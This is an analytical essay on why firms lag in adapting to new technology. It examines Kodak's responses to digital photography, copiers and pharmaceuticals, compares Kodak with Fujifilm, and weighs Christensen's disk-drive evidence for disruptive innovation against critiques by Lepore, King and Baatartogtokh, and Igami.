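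In 1992 Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, complained that Kodak was doing too much in digital imaging. He described a "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he believed was costing the company $200 million to $400 million a year. Kodak's reputation for doing too little came twenty years later. It is hard to find any adaptation lag in its consumer camera business. Kodak entered the market years before it was profitable to do so, and it was ahead of its rivals in the United States when the mass market arrived.

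Photo CD, introduced in 1992, is better evidence of lag. A customer took pictures on ordinary film, and a processing shop scanned them onto a disc at about 18 million pixels each. The disc cost $20 and the player another $350 to $500. The player showed the pictures on a television, which at the time could display only a sixteenth of their resolution. Kodak had designed the system for estate agents, professional photographers and other businesses that used many images, but marketed it to families, who did not want it.

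Vinokurova and Kapoor explain that the consumer business was Kodak's largest and had the most money for a launch. Kodak therefore chose whom to offer the product to based on its internal budgets rather than on who was likely to use it. This looks like what Clark Gilbert called routine rigidity, in which a firm funds something new but handles it through old processes. Yet the working paper's summary table of the evidence does not list organisational inertia.

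### Three causes, and how they changed

If inertia was limited, something else has to explain the failure. The working paper by Vinokurova and Kapoor proposes three causes:

- High aspirations. Managers compared each new business with film, which was so profitable that the others looked poor.
- Uncertainty. Nobody knew when customers would take up digital photography, which uses would come first or how a company could make money from it.
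- An "illusion of resilience". Film kept growing in the 1990s because its replacement was late, so the old technology looked healthier than it was.

The causes reinforced one another. When a digital product lost money, managers could not tell whether the product was bad, the business model was wrong or the market had not yet developed. Meanwhile, film was thriving. Kodak changed chief executives and strategies, and it narrowed its search before the uncertainty was resolved.

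The third cause is hard to reconcile with the 1978 forecast. The forecast implied good film sales in 1995, so those sales would not have reassured managers who expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s. Either the forecast had little influence on the people in charge or the illusion mostly affected outsiders. Stock-market analysts did keep predicting demand for film for years.

The explanation also changed between versions. In the published article, Vinokurova and Kapoor keep aspirations and uncertainty, but their third cause is the short-term cost of new ventures and the resulting pressure from analysts and credit-rating agencies. Their early draft listed ambiguous feedback, uncertain timing, the cost of adjusting to a new business model, and luck. Uncertain timing is in all three versions and has the best support, because Kodak's own target for breaking even was six years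 away. The record does not show how much each of the other causes mattered.

### Film factories and digital parts

Willy Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003 and later taught at Harvard Business School. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, Shih (2016) argues that even success in digital cameras could never have been as valuable as film had been, because film was very hard to make and digital cameras were not.

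To make colour film, a factory coated plastic rolls 60 inches wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals. The rolls moved at 300 feet a minute, each layer had to have a precise thickness, and workers did everything in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to challenge Kodak seriously. Digital cameras used general-purpose semiconductor technology, and a good engineer could build one from parts that suppliers would sell to anyone. Hundreds of companies did so, and margins were thin.

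The film factories were also hard to shrink. Suppose a coating line costs $100 million a year to run, however much film it makes. That is $1 a roll at 100 million rolls a year, and $5 a roll at 20 million. If the company raises its price to cover the difference, more customers leave. Shih recalls one type of film whose yearly sales fell to less than a single production batch. Sales of cinema film covered much of the factories' overhead for a while, but when theatres changed to digital projection, Kodak could not cut costs fast enough.

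On this account, a firm can switch on time and still shrink drastically if the new business is worth much less than the old one. Shih's own division at Kodak had a leading position in digital cameras, but this did not save the company.

### Copiers, the closest match to inertia

In their working paper, Vinokurova and Kapoor identify Kodak's copier business as the closest match to the usual accounts of inertia. In 1975 Kodak introduced the Ektaprint, an office copier that was simpler and more reliable than anything Xerox had. David Kearns, who later ran Xerox, wrote that it was as if an atomic bomb had been dropped on his company. Kodak had more than half of the market for high-volume machines by 1978, but its share had fallen below 20 percent by 1984.

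Kodak sold its photographic products through dealers, but copier customers usually rented expensive machines directly from the maker and paid by the copy. A copier maker therefore needed its own national sales and service force. Xerox had 13,500 copier salespeople in 1975, while Kodak had between 300 and 500. The working paper attributes Kodak's reluctance to build a larger force partly to its attachment to the photographic business model.

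In the published article, Vinokurova and Kapoor emphasise Xerox more. Kodak's success led Xerox to reorganise its product development and manufacturing, and Xerox spent almost as much on copier research as Kodak spent on all its research. IBM also entered the high-volume market in 1982 and nearly halved Kodak's share.

Kodak was losing market share before most of this happened. From 1978 to 1983 the high-volume market grew by 46 percent a year and Kodak's sales by 28 percent. At those rates, a share of 50 percent would fall to about 26 percent in five years (50 × (1.28/1.46)⁵). In 1976 an analyst had warned that Kodak's technical lead would shrink and that it lacked the sales and service strength of its rivals. Kodak nevertheless expanded in what its chief executive called "an orderly way". It bought IBM's copier sales and service organisation only in 1988, ten years after its share had peaked.

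This could be a lag of several years, because managers had a temporary advantage, had heard that it was temporary and did not build what they needed to exploit it. The managers could reply that good service mattered more than speed and that nobody was going to outspend Xerox. To decide between these explanations, a historian would need to know what Kodak in 1978 expected a larger sales force to cost and earn.

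It is unclear how badly the copier business did later. The division that contained it lost $151 million in 1992, but Govatos believed that most of Kodak's electronic photography losses, which he put at $200 million or more a year, were in the same division. If he was right, copiers and the division's other products may have made a profit that was outweighed by those losses. In any case, Vinokurova and Kapoor find it difficult to connect mistakes Kodak made with copiers in the 1970s to its bankruptcy in 2012.

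### Critics and former managers

Some historians judge Kodak's managers more harshly. They argue that the managers compared every alternative with film, concluded that each was inferior and put their best efforts into improving film. When the managers did turn to electronics, they tried to control the whole system, from the camera to the print, as they had with film.

Executives' speeches give this some support. In 1982 the chief executive, Walter Fallon, said that a frame of 35mm film held 40 times as much information as the electronic sensors of the day. In 1986 another executive, Wilbur Prezzano, said that even Kodak's new sensor fell short of film by a factor of 15. Vinokurova and Kapoor cite both as signs that managers judged digital progress against film quality.

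Both men described the present accurately, but their two figures together showed that the gap had fallen from 40 to 15 in four years. If it kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, sensors would match film about eleven years later, in 1997. Comparing sensors with 35mm film also set the wrong standard for most customers. A family with a $50 camera was getting pictures equivalent to a little over two million pixels, so a digital camera could appeal to them long before it matched 35mm film. A preoccupation with the best film would explain why Photo CD offered 18 million pixels to people with ordinary televisions.

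The defence of Kodak has a different weakness, because much of it comes from people who worked there. Shih calls the criticism that Kodak held back digital products to protect film "overblown", but he is defending a business he ran. Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 people, including Fisher, Shih and Sasson. Most had last worked in digital products, research, strategy, law or finance, and only a few had been running film businesses. Someone who led a digital project that lost money has a motive to say that the market developed late.

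But they could just as easily have blamed their colleagues in film, as supporters of a rejected project often do. Whatever Kodak's former managers say, the dates, prices and losses are enough to refute the claim that the company ignored digital photography. Their testimony matters more for understanding motives, such as why Kodak sold Photo CD to families or was slow to build its copier sales force.

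Shih's account is most credible where it reflects badly on his own side. He recalls that senior people from the old businesses felt entitled to jobs in the new ones, or wanted to control the sales channels for digital products, and that this caused internal strife. He also admits that management did not fully recognise how digital photography would affect printing.

That last mistake was expensive. Antonio Perez, who had come from Hewlett-Packard, became Kodak's chief executive in 2005, and in 2007 the company launched a line of home inkjet printers. It expected people to print their growing collections of digital pictures and buy ink. Apple introduced the iPhone the same year, and people increasingly viewed pictures on screens instead. The printer business needed cash while Kodak was also paying to close film factories, and the company ran out of money. As at Polaroid, the company still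 believed in prints under a chief executive from outside, although Perez may have formed that belief independently during his career in printers.

### A standard inherited from film

An aspiration level is the result a decision-maker treats as good enough, such as the acceptable return on capital in Nelson and Winter's simulations. Kodak's came from film, which was an unusually good business. The question is whether managers had a reason to keep using that level or had merely inherited it.

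By ordinary financial reasoning, an investment is worth making if it earns more than the same money could earn elsewhere at similar risk, so film's returns were the wrong standard for judging a new business. Suppose investors can get 10 percent elsewhere, film earns 30 percent on its capital, and a new business would earn 14 percent. A billion dollars in the new business would bring in $140 million a year rather than $100 million, so the company should invest, but managers who insist on close to 30 percent will refuse.

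Film's 30 percent return would be relevant if another billion dollars invested in film earned the same. That was unlikely at Kodak, where growth in the film business had slowed to 4 percent a year by the early 1980s.

Kodak's costs are a better argument for the high standard. Shih points out that a digital business with thin margins cannot cover the expenses of an old one, so a company with Kodak's factories and payroll had some reason to look for products with high margins. That still would not justify refusing a business that covered its own costs and helped pay the company's other costs.

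The results of the three large ventures, reported in Vinokurova and Kapoor's paper and working paper, show what the standard can and can't explain.

| Venture | What managers aimed for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers | A 10 percent return by 1995 for the division that included them | Division lost $151 million in 1992 and $137 million in 1993; Kodak sold the copier sales and service business in 1996 |
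| Pharmaceuticals | A place among the 20 largest drug companies by 2000 | Health division made 26 percent of company earnings on 25 percent of revenue in 1991; Kodak sold the drug businesses in 1994 |
| Digital photography | Break-even in 1997 | Lost $440 million in 1997; broke even in 2003 |

A high aspiration level does not explain these outcomes very well. Digital photography lost money for years, so it would have failed a 10 percent test as well as a 30 percent one. The copier division had an ordinary target and missed it. The health division had about the same profit margin as the company as a whole, including film. Kodak sold the drug businesses mainly because it needed capital for other things and had too much debt.

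The standard better explains which businesses Kodak entered. Kay Whitmore, a later chief executive, said that the company made high-volume copiers "because that's where the profits are". This left about 60 percent of the copier market to others, and Xerox could spread its research costs over the part Kodak had given up. In 1988 Kodak paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, partly because drugs had high margins. Critics complained that it had paid 23 times earnings for a mediocre drug company when it could have bought a premium battery company for 10 times.

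Kodak chose inkjet printing for the same reason. In 2000, analysts at Lehman Brothers urged it to own inkjet technology because ink was one of the few products whose margins rivalled those of film. Kodak therefore kept choosing high-profit markets, and in copiers and printers it met strong incumbents determined to defend their profits.

If managers had thought the standard through, they should have lowered it as film's prospects worsened. Film sales began to fall in 2001, yet several years later Kodak still bet on a product with film-like margins. But Hewlett-Packard was already earning those margins, and independent analysts recommended the same approach. The standard looks to me more like a habit left over from the film business than a considered judgment, but the evidence is thin.

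An inherited standard also differs from an outdated belief, such as the one about film at Polaroid, which better information could have corrected. Kodak's managers could have forecast the digital market perfectly and still found it disappointing by that standard. The taste for sugar similarly persists in people who know how many calories they need.

### What Fujifilm did differently

Fujifilm is the closest thing to a control for Kodak because it made the same product, faced the same change and survived. Vinokurova and Kapoor found that the two companies spent similar shares of their sales on research and development, so it is hard to attribute Kodak's failure to a lack of research.

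The two companies also responded to digital photography in similar ways. In 1984 Fujifilm showed a system for viewing film pictures on a television, two years after Kodak demonstrated one. In 1996 Kodak, Fujifilm and three other Japanese companies launched the Advanced Photo System, a new film format with some digital features. They expected to sell eight million cameras in 1997 and sold fewer than half that. Both companies made consumer digital cameras in the 1990s. If products that combined film with digital technology were a sign of inertia, both companies showed it.

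The companies differed in how they used their expertise in chemistry. According to Shih, Fujifilm successfully applied its skills in organic chemistry and high-speed coating to other products that involved complex materials. It also went into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics.

Kodak had the same idea early on. Its laboratories held 500,000 chemical compounds left over from film research, and it bought Sterling partly to turn some of them into drugs. It also owned Eastman Chemical, a large business that George Eastman had founded to supply his film factories. But Kodak had borrowed to buy Sterling, and by 1993 it owed $9.5 billion. Fisher said that the photography, chemical and drug businesses all needed capital and that only film was generating significant cash.

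Kodak then sold the Sterling businesses for a total of about $6.2 billion, spun off Eastman Chemical and concentrated on photography. If its forecasters were right, film had perhaps ten years left. The decision to concentrate on photography separates Kodak from Fujifilm more clearly than any other. It may have been a mistake, but it is hard to call it inertia, because it broke sharply with recent policy and a newly hired outsider carried it out under pressure from debt.

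Comparing only two companies can't establish that this decision caused the difference in outcome. Kodak was much larger, with a peak workforce of more than 145,000 compared with Fujifilm's 81,000, and the two had different home markets and different debts. Fujifilm's course was also less obviously right in the 1990s than it looks now. Shih notes that following it would have meant Kodak giving up a great consumer business.

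Survival is an imperfect measure of adaptation. Eastman Chemical became a major producer of chemicals, fibres and plastics. If Kodak had kept it, the combined company might well have survived, and people might now cite Kodak as a case of successful adaptation, even if its cameras, film and printers had done just as badly.

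## Christensen's disruption cases and the attempts to check them

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that good management can make a leading firm fail. He drew most of his early evidence from makers of hard disk drives. Unlike Kodak and Polaroid, which each faced one major change of technology, disk-drive makers faced a new size of drive every few years, so historians can study how several generations of leading firms handled the same kind of change. A friend had recommended the industry to Christensen as the closest thing in business to fruit flies, which geneticists study because they breed quickly.

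In an earlier article, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), Christensen had asked why the large, integrated firms that first led the industry found it so hard to repeat their success. He suspected that technology moved too fast for them. To test this, he compiled the specifications of every drive that any company in the world introduced between 1975 and 1994, taking some of his figures from Disk/Trend Report, a trade publication. He used the database to see which firms sold each new technology first and how long the others took to follow. He concluded that his suspicion was wrong, because the losing firms had kept up with much harder changes than the ones that ruined them.

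He therefore divided new technologies by their effect on customers. A sustaining technology improves a product in ways that existing customers already value. A disruptive technology makes the product worse for those customers at first, but it is typically "cheaper, simpler, smaller", according to the book as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014). It sells first in a new market, then improves until it can take the old one.

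### From 14-inch drives to 1.8-inch drives

A drive's size is the diameter of its disks. The 14-inch Winchester drive replaced removable disk packs in the 1970s, and smaller drives followed.

| Drive | First buyers | What established makers did | Christensen's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch Winchester, 1970s | Makers of mainframe computers | Leaders in disk packs led the change | Sustaining |
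| 8-inch, 1978–80 | Makers of minicomputers | Two-thirds never sold one; the rest were about two years late | Disruptive |
| 5.25-inch, 1980 | Makers of desktop computers | Half had one by 1985; on average they were two years late | Disruptive |
| 3.5-inch, 1984 | Makers of portable and small desktop computers | 35 percent had one by 1988 | Disruptive |
| 2.5-inch, 1989 | Makers of notebook computers | One of them had 95 percent of the market by the end of 1990 | Sustaining |
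| 1.8-inch, 1992 | Makers of portable heart monitors | Entrants had 98 percent of the market in 1995 | Disruptive |

In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost $3,000, or $50 a megabyte. A typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost $2,000, or $200 a megabyte, and it took five times as long to find data. Minicomputer makers had no reason to want the smaller drive, but it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and took up about a quarter of the space, which mattered a great deal to makers of desktop computers.

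Christensen calls a setting like the minicomputer market a value network. It includes the buyers and suppliers a firm deals with, the qualities those buyers rank highest, and the costs and profit margins of serving them. The same drive can be a poor product in one value network and a good one in another.

The small drives later moved into the larger markets because they improved faster than buyers' needs grew. From 1980 to 1990, the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives rose by about 50 percent a year, while the capacity of the drive in a typical desktop computer rose by about 25 percent. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives could hold enough for the smaller mainframes and were cheaper per megabyte than 14-inch drives. Every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry.

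### Who led each change

Christensen classed most changes in the industry as sustaining and only a few as disruptive. He found that established firms led every sustaining change and entrants led every disruptive one. Two years after the first 8-inch drive appeared, four of the six firms making 8-inch drives were entrants. Two years after the first 5.25-inch drive, entrants were 80 percent of the firms making that size.

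Some of the sustaining changes were very expensive. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on thin-film heads, a new type of the component that reads and writes data. About sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four used thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. So the established firms had money and were willing to risk it on difficult technology.

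The established firms could also build the small drives. The 8-inch models they introduced in 1981 performed almost exactly as well as the entrants'. Their failure differed from the one in photolithography, where Kasper and GCA invested in new machines but could not make them work well enough. In Clark Gilbert's terms, the disk-drive makers had resource rigidity but showed little sign of routine rigidity in their engineering.

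Christensen's classification of the changes is open to dispute. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), objected that Christensen gave no clear criteria for telling whether a technology is disruptive. The 2.5-inch drive, for example, held much less data than the size before it, as the earlier small drives had. An entrant, Prairietek, announced it first and made nearly all of the first $30 million in sales. Christensen nevertheless classed it as sustaining, because the computer makers who already bought 3.5-inch drives wanted something smaller and lighter. Conner Peripherals, one of their suppliers, took the market within a year, and Prairietek went bankrupt.

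That classification is defensible, since anyone could have asked those customers in 1989 what they wanted. But it makes half of Christensen's result less surprising. If a sustaining technology is one that existing customers want, their suppliers would naturally lead in selling it. Christensen also sorted the changes after he knew who had won.

The number of entrants is another reason for caution. The industry had 17 firms in 1976, and another 129 entered over the next two decades. With so many newcomers, entrants would probably have made up most of the producers of any new kind of drive, unless it was very expensive to develop. By 1995, 16 of the original 17 firms (94 percent) had failed or sold their drive business. Of the 129 entrants, 109 (84 percent) failed, although many of them had spent fewer years in the market. The stronger evidence is that two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never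 sold an 8-inch drive, although they could plainly have made one.

### Seagate and the 3.5-inch drive

Seagate Technology entered the disk drive industry in 1980 with the first 5.25-inch drives. They held 5 or 10 megabytes, when minicomputer makers wanted 40 or 60. Seagate and the other early producers sold to whoever would buy, and found their market in desktop computers. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* points out that Seagate had become an established firm by the mid-1980s.

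In 1984 a Scottish entrant, Rodime, developed the first 3.5-inch drive. Less than a year later, Seagate had working prototypes of its own, based on an idea from its engineers. Marketing staff showed them to existing customers, such as IBM and resellers of full-sized desktop computers, who wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines. The prototypes offered 20 megabytes at a higher cost, and these customers had little use for a smaller drive in a full-sized computer.

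The marketing staff and the executives also argued that a 3.5-inch drive could never be as cheap per megabyte as a 5.25-inch one. The program manager lowered his sales forecast, and the executives cancelled the project. They reasoned that the same engineers would bring in more revenue working on new 5.25-inch products, which had larger markets.

People from Seagate and another drive maker founded Conner Peripherals, which began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987. Its first-year revenue was $113 million, nearly all of it from Compaq, a computer maker that had invested $30 million to help start Conner. By the time Seagate shipped its first 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth.

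Seagate's adaptation lag was probably shorter than the three years between its prototype and its product. Sales of 3.5-inch drives did not become significant until 1987, so a launch in 1985 might have earned very little. But Compaq's investment shows that a large buyer wanted such a drive before Conner had shipped any. If switching became the better choice around the time of that investment, Seagate lagged by a year or two.

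Seagate could have made a rough forecast in 1985. Suppose that the capacity of 3.5-inch drives grew by 50 percent a year and desktop buyers' needs by 25 percent, the rates that Christensen gives for 5.25-inch drives and their buyers. Starting from the prototype's 20 megabytes and the lower of the customers' two figures, the capacities in megabytes would be:

| Year | 3.5-inch drive | Desktop buyers' needs |
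|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 20 | 40 |
| 1986 | 30 | 50 |
| 1987 | 45 | 63 |
| 1988 | 68 | 78 |
| 1989 | 101 | 98 |

These figures imply that the small drive would have enough capacity for desktop computers by about 1989, and Christensen dates the actual point to 1988. Seagate's managers in 1985 would have had to guess the growth rates, but the company had been improving drives for five years. Its customers had accurately described what they wanted for their next machines, which was little help in predicting what they would want in 1989. Judging the small drive by its first year was the same error as in the competency trap.

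Fear of cannibalization is a natural alternative explanation, and Igami later tried to estimate its effect across the industry. It could explain Seagate's reluctance to sell small drives for desktop computers, but not its weak sales for portable computers, where it had no 5.25-inch sales to protect. Christensen cites industry observers who said that, as of 1991, almost none of Seagate's 3.5-inch drives had gone to makers of portables. Most went to its usual desktop customers, many with frames to fit slots made for 5.25-inch drives. Conner's head start with Compaq may explain some of this, but Seagate had had the right product for three years by then.

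### Sound decisions inside an old process

Christensen's account supports two readings. He praises the firms that failed as aggressive, innovative and attentive to customers, and he writes that Seagate's executives read their own market very accurately. On this reading, the firms made reasonable choices that turned out badly. But he also writes that customers held the firms "captive", and he warns against "blindly following" the rule of staying close to customers. On this second reading, the firms kept following a procedure after it had begun to harm them.

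*Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) explains the mechanism more clearly. It combines two older theories. One, resource dependence, holds that outsiders who supply what a firm needs to survive, above all its customers, have considerable control over what it does. The other describes how proposals compete for money inside a firm. A proposal needs what Christensen and Bower call impetus, the backing of managers willing to push it. Projects for powerful customers gain impetus and get funded, while projects for customers who do not yet exist "languish for lack of impetus and resources".

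Reasoned delay requires someone to compare waiting with switching, but this process does not. Seagate's executives did compare two projects, and they chose sensibly given their sales forecasts. But those forecasts came from a procedure that consulted only existing customers, who were the wrong people to show the drive to. Seagate's procedure therefore never collected the relevant information, whereas the gauge maker's managers had an outdated belief.

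The procedure also has the history that a claim of adaptation lag requires. It had worked well when firms used it to direct more than $100 million at a time into thin-film heads that customers wanted. In 1980 Seagate found new customers by trial and error, but five years later it was asking only those customers. Christensen remarks that each of these firms seemed able to find a new market once, when it entered the industry, and then lost the ability. But an entrant has no existing customers to ask, so these firms may have found new markets mostly out of necessity.

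The speed of the change to 2.5-inch drives fits this account well. Quantum, Seagate, Western Digital and Maxtor all had a 2.5-inch drive by late 1991, about two years after the first one appeared. They moved quickly because their customers had asked for this drive, not because they had become better at spotting small drives. Firms with this routine respond quickly to any incentive that reaches them through existing customers and slowly to others.

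A defender of the managers could argue that following current customers was a good policy because most changes in the industry were sustaining. Such a policy can be worth keeping even if it occasionally fails badly. Whether the managers should have made exceptions depends on how much an occasional failure cost and how much it would have cost to consult a few outsiders as well. In Christensen's account of Seagate, nobody estimated either cost.

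The 1996 paper is therefore consistent with the executives having made their last decision by reasoned choice, and with fixed routine having kept the new market out of their figures. Christensen and Bower place the problem outside the technology, writing that capable firms may fail when an innovation "does not address the foreseeable needs of their current customers". Christensen later revised his explanation, saying in a 2014 interview that a professor at Tuck had used a mathematical model to show that his original causal mechanism was wrong.

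### Excavators, steel and Lepore's criticism

Christensen applied the theory to other industries, and Slate (2014) lists the main examples. Makers of mechanical excavators, which move the bucket with cables, lost to makers of hydraulic ones. Department stores lost to discount stores, and large steel companies lost to minimills, which are smaller plants that melt scrap.

Steel is the clearest of these cases. Minimills took over cheap products, such as the reinforcing bars in concrete, then moved up to better ones. In the 2014 interview, Christensen said that U.S. Steel had stopped making reinforcing bar, rails and structural beams, and now made only sheet steel, at the top of the market. Each retreat removed less profitable products, so each could look like good management. He also said that North America had 316 department stores in 1960 and fewer than ten by 2014.

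Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked Christensen's evidence in *The Disruption Machine* (New Yorker, June 2014). She accused him of choosing cases to suit his theory and of treating some firms as failures when they went on doing well, such as Seagate, which was still a leading drive maker. She also said his account of steel left out labour unions, a major difference between U.S. Steel and the minimills. She called his reasoning circular because it assumes that a company that fails must have failed to disrupt, and that one that succeeds just hasn't failed yet.

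In an interview reported in Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, Christensen called the article "a criminal act of dishonesty" and said he had answered all her points in later books and articles. He also denied that disruption was a theory about survival. He described it as a process and gave the example of U.S. Steel, which still existed but had lost one product after another.

That answer works for steel, but it reduces the theory to a more modest claim than the book's. The subtitle is *When New Technologies Cause Great Firms to Fail*, and the chapter on disk drives describes leading firms as "toppled". Lepore was right that the book could mislead a reader about what happened to Seagate. Her point is weaker against the story of the 3.5-inch drive, because Christensen himself reports that Seagate began selling the drive in 1988 and was later among the leaders in another new kind of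 head.

Christensen replied that union labour made up only 5 to 7 percent of a traditional steel plant's costs, too little to explain much. But that figure was for plants in 2014, and it's not clear whether it includes what the companies owed to retired workers, which was the heavier burden. American steel companies had agreed to generous pensions and health care while trade laws protected them from foreign competition. When that protection ended, a shrinking workforce had to pay for a growing number of retirees. Such a company could have fully understood minimills and still been unable to afford a response.

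### What experts thought of 77 cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh made the largest check of Christensen's case histories. Christensen had answered earlier statistical tests by arguing that their measures were too blunt and that close study of individual cases supported him. King and Baatartogtokh therefore examined the cases, and published their results in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015.

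Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. For each example, they surveyed and interviewed at least one expert, often a historian or a business professor. They promised the experts anonymity and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of the conversation. They asked about four conditions they considered essential to the theory.

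| Condition | Cases that met it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements outran what customers could use | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the new product | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result of it | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Seven of the 77 cases (9 percent) met all four conditions. The coding favoured Christensen, because King and Baatartogtokh counted a condition as met whenever the experts on a case disagreed about it. If the conditions were independent, chance alone would produce four or five such cases. The conditions therefore seem to occur together little more often than chance would predict, even in examples that Christensen and Raynor chose.

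The test behind the 9 percent figure is too strict for measuring adaptation lag, though. The condition that removed the most cases was overshoot, in which incumbents improve their products beyond what customers can use. But a new product can catch up with customers' needs whether or not the old one has exceeded them. If we require only that incumbents could have responded and floundered anyway, between 18 and 47 of the 77 cases qualify, or 23 to 61 percent. The range is wide because the published totals give 47 cases for one of these conditions and 48 for the other, but not how many cases met both (the minimum is 47 + 48 − 77 = 18).

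Even those cases may not be lags. The survey questions covered whether incumbents could have made a simpler and cheaper product at a profit, and whether the law or a contract prevented them. But a firm that could do something profitable may still have better uses for its money. One expert on airlines thought an established carrier would have needed different aircraft, new workers and new airports to copy the low-cost airlines, and that it was right to adapt without changing its whole business. Another expert thought Sony should have left the television business when flat displays replaced tubes, instead of losing money trying to defend its position.

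In King and Baatartogtokh's article, an expert on small disk drives gave the most direct support for the view that managers made reasoned choices. He said that strong firms tended to adopt disruptive innovations, while weaker ones took what profit they could from a declining market, and that "on average", managers "make the right choices". He based this on his own research, which the article does not present. Seagate does not fit his view well. King and Baatartogtokh accept that it overlooked the value of the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead, although they add that it usually responded well to such threats.

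They also suggest why entrants might win even when incumbents make no mistakes. In at least 30 percent of the cases, a new opportunity such as the internet attracted a rush of firms trying different business models. Incumbents tried some of these models too, but there were far more entrants, so an entrant was more likely to find the best one. The 129 newcomers to the disk-drive industry would have had the same advantage. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changed conditions rewarded size, and a few well-placed firms, old or new, took the market. A later summary of the study, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, concludes that disruption as Christensen described it does happen, but the conditions for it are rare.

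Many of the study's cases rest on only one or two anonymous experts, all of whom knew the outcome. King was also not neutral, since he had already published research on incumbents in the disk-drive industry, which he cites as evidence against the theory. His results are still more informative than Lepore's about the cases as a group, because he asked experts the same questions about every case.

### Forecasting which small product will win

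In 1995 Christensen and Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive in a way that was "eerily familiar". Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, publicly disagreed. They replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had described. But by 2015 the industry had stopped making 1.8-inch drives, and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes dominated.

Marks's firm had made a fortune from a small drive that Seagate had turned down, so he very likely knew the danger. The incumbents that stayed out of the 1.8-inch market were again following their customers, and this time it was the right decision. Three of the four drive sizes that Christensen classed as disruptive went on to take a larger market from the size before them.

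He misjudged other products as well. In 2003 he and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging, but improved scanners confined it to specialised uses such as prenatal care. He also expected the iPhone to fail. He had compared it with Nokia's phones and classed it as a sustaining innovation in a market with strong incumbents. He later said he should have seen it as a disruptive competitor to the laptop.

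Correcting these errors makes Seagate's managers look better. In 1985 they had only two earlier examples to learn from, the 8-inch drive and their own 5.25-inch one, and they had reasonable grounds to doubt that a 20-megabyte drive would take over the desktop. But those doubts did not justify ignoring portable computers. Seagate's engineers already had working prototypes, which the company could easily have shown to a few firms trying to build a smaller machine.

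## Disk drives: estimating how much of the delay cannibalization explains

Christensen explained the drive makers' delays by the customers they listened to. Mitsuru Igami studied the same industry and asked how late incumbents would have moved if their managers had calculated perfectly and delayed only to protect sales of their old drives. In a 2017 article in the Journal of Political Economy, he estimated that cannibalization explains at least 57 percent of the gap between incumbents and entrants. If he is right, much of what looks like adaptation lag in this industry was a rational decision to wait.

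He described the method at length in a May 2013 draft, which gave a figure of 51 percent. The detailed numbers below come from that draft.

### How far behind the incumbents were

Igami took his data from the yearly Disk/Trend Report, which covers 178 firms between 1977 and 1999. Across four changes of drive size, only about half of the incumbents moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years after the entrants. The others gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank.

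Some of this gap could come from how researchers count entrants. A firm that considers making a new drive and decides against it usually leaves no record, so the recorded entrants are mostly firms that were already serious about making one. To check this, Igami ran a regression that treated every entrant as if it had been considering the new size from when the industry agreed on it, even if the firm did not exist yet. This makes entrants look slower than they were. Incumbents were still only about half as likely as entrants to adopt in a given year, after controlling for each firm's home region, its type of business and the number of competitors.

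For his main estimate he used only the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes competed for use in desktop computers. That left 11 incumbents at the start and 14 potential entrants, so the 57 percent estimate is based on the decisions of about 25 firms.

### Structural estimation in three steps

A regression can show that incumbents were slower, but it can't show how fast they would have been with no old drives to protect, because every incumbent had some. Structural estimation is meant to address this problem. Researchers write down a model of how firms decide, then find the costs that make firms in the model behave most like the real ones. They can then change one feature of the model and see how much the firms' behaviour changes.

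The first step is to estimate how buyers choose between old and new drives. Attractive drives tend to cost more, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Igami corrected for this partly by using prices in other regions. A drive that is expensive both in the United States and abroad probably costs more to make, since local tastes would affect only one price. The correction more than tripled his estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price. His estimates imply that a typical buyer would pay about $280 more for a 3.5-inch drive than for a 5.25-inch drive of the same capacity, and about $250 more for a drive with twice the capacity.

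The second step is to estimate profits. Disk/Trend Report gave prices and quantities but not production costs, so he inferred the costs by assuming that each firm ships the quantity that maximizes its profit. Suppose that a drive sells for $300, and that shipping one more would lower the price enough to reduce the firm's revenue from its other sales by $40. The extra drive then adds $260 to revenue. If the firm chooses to stop at that quantity, another drive must cost about $260 to make. From these costs, he could calculate a firm's profit from selling old drives, new drives or both, for any number of competitors.

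The third step estimates the cost of innovating. Each year, an incumbent in the model can close and collect a sell-off value, carry on as before, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive. A potential entrant pays its own one-off cost or drops out. All the firms know how demand will develop until 1998, and they correctly judge how likely their rivals are to make each choice. Each firm's costs vary randomly, so the model gives a probability for each decision.

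Igami solved the model backwards from 1998. Once he knew what each position was worth that year, he could find the best decision for 1997, then 1996, and so on to the beginning. He repeated this with different costs and kept the ones that made the firms' actual decisions most likely. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2011, he called this a "revealed preference" argument, meaning that if a move would have been very profitable but few firms made it, it must have been expensive.

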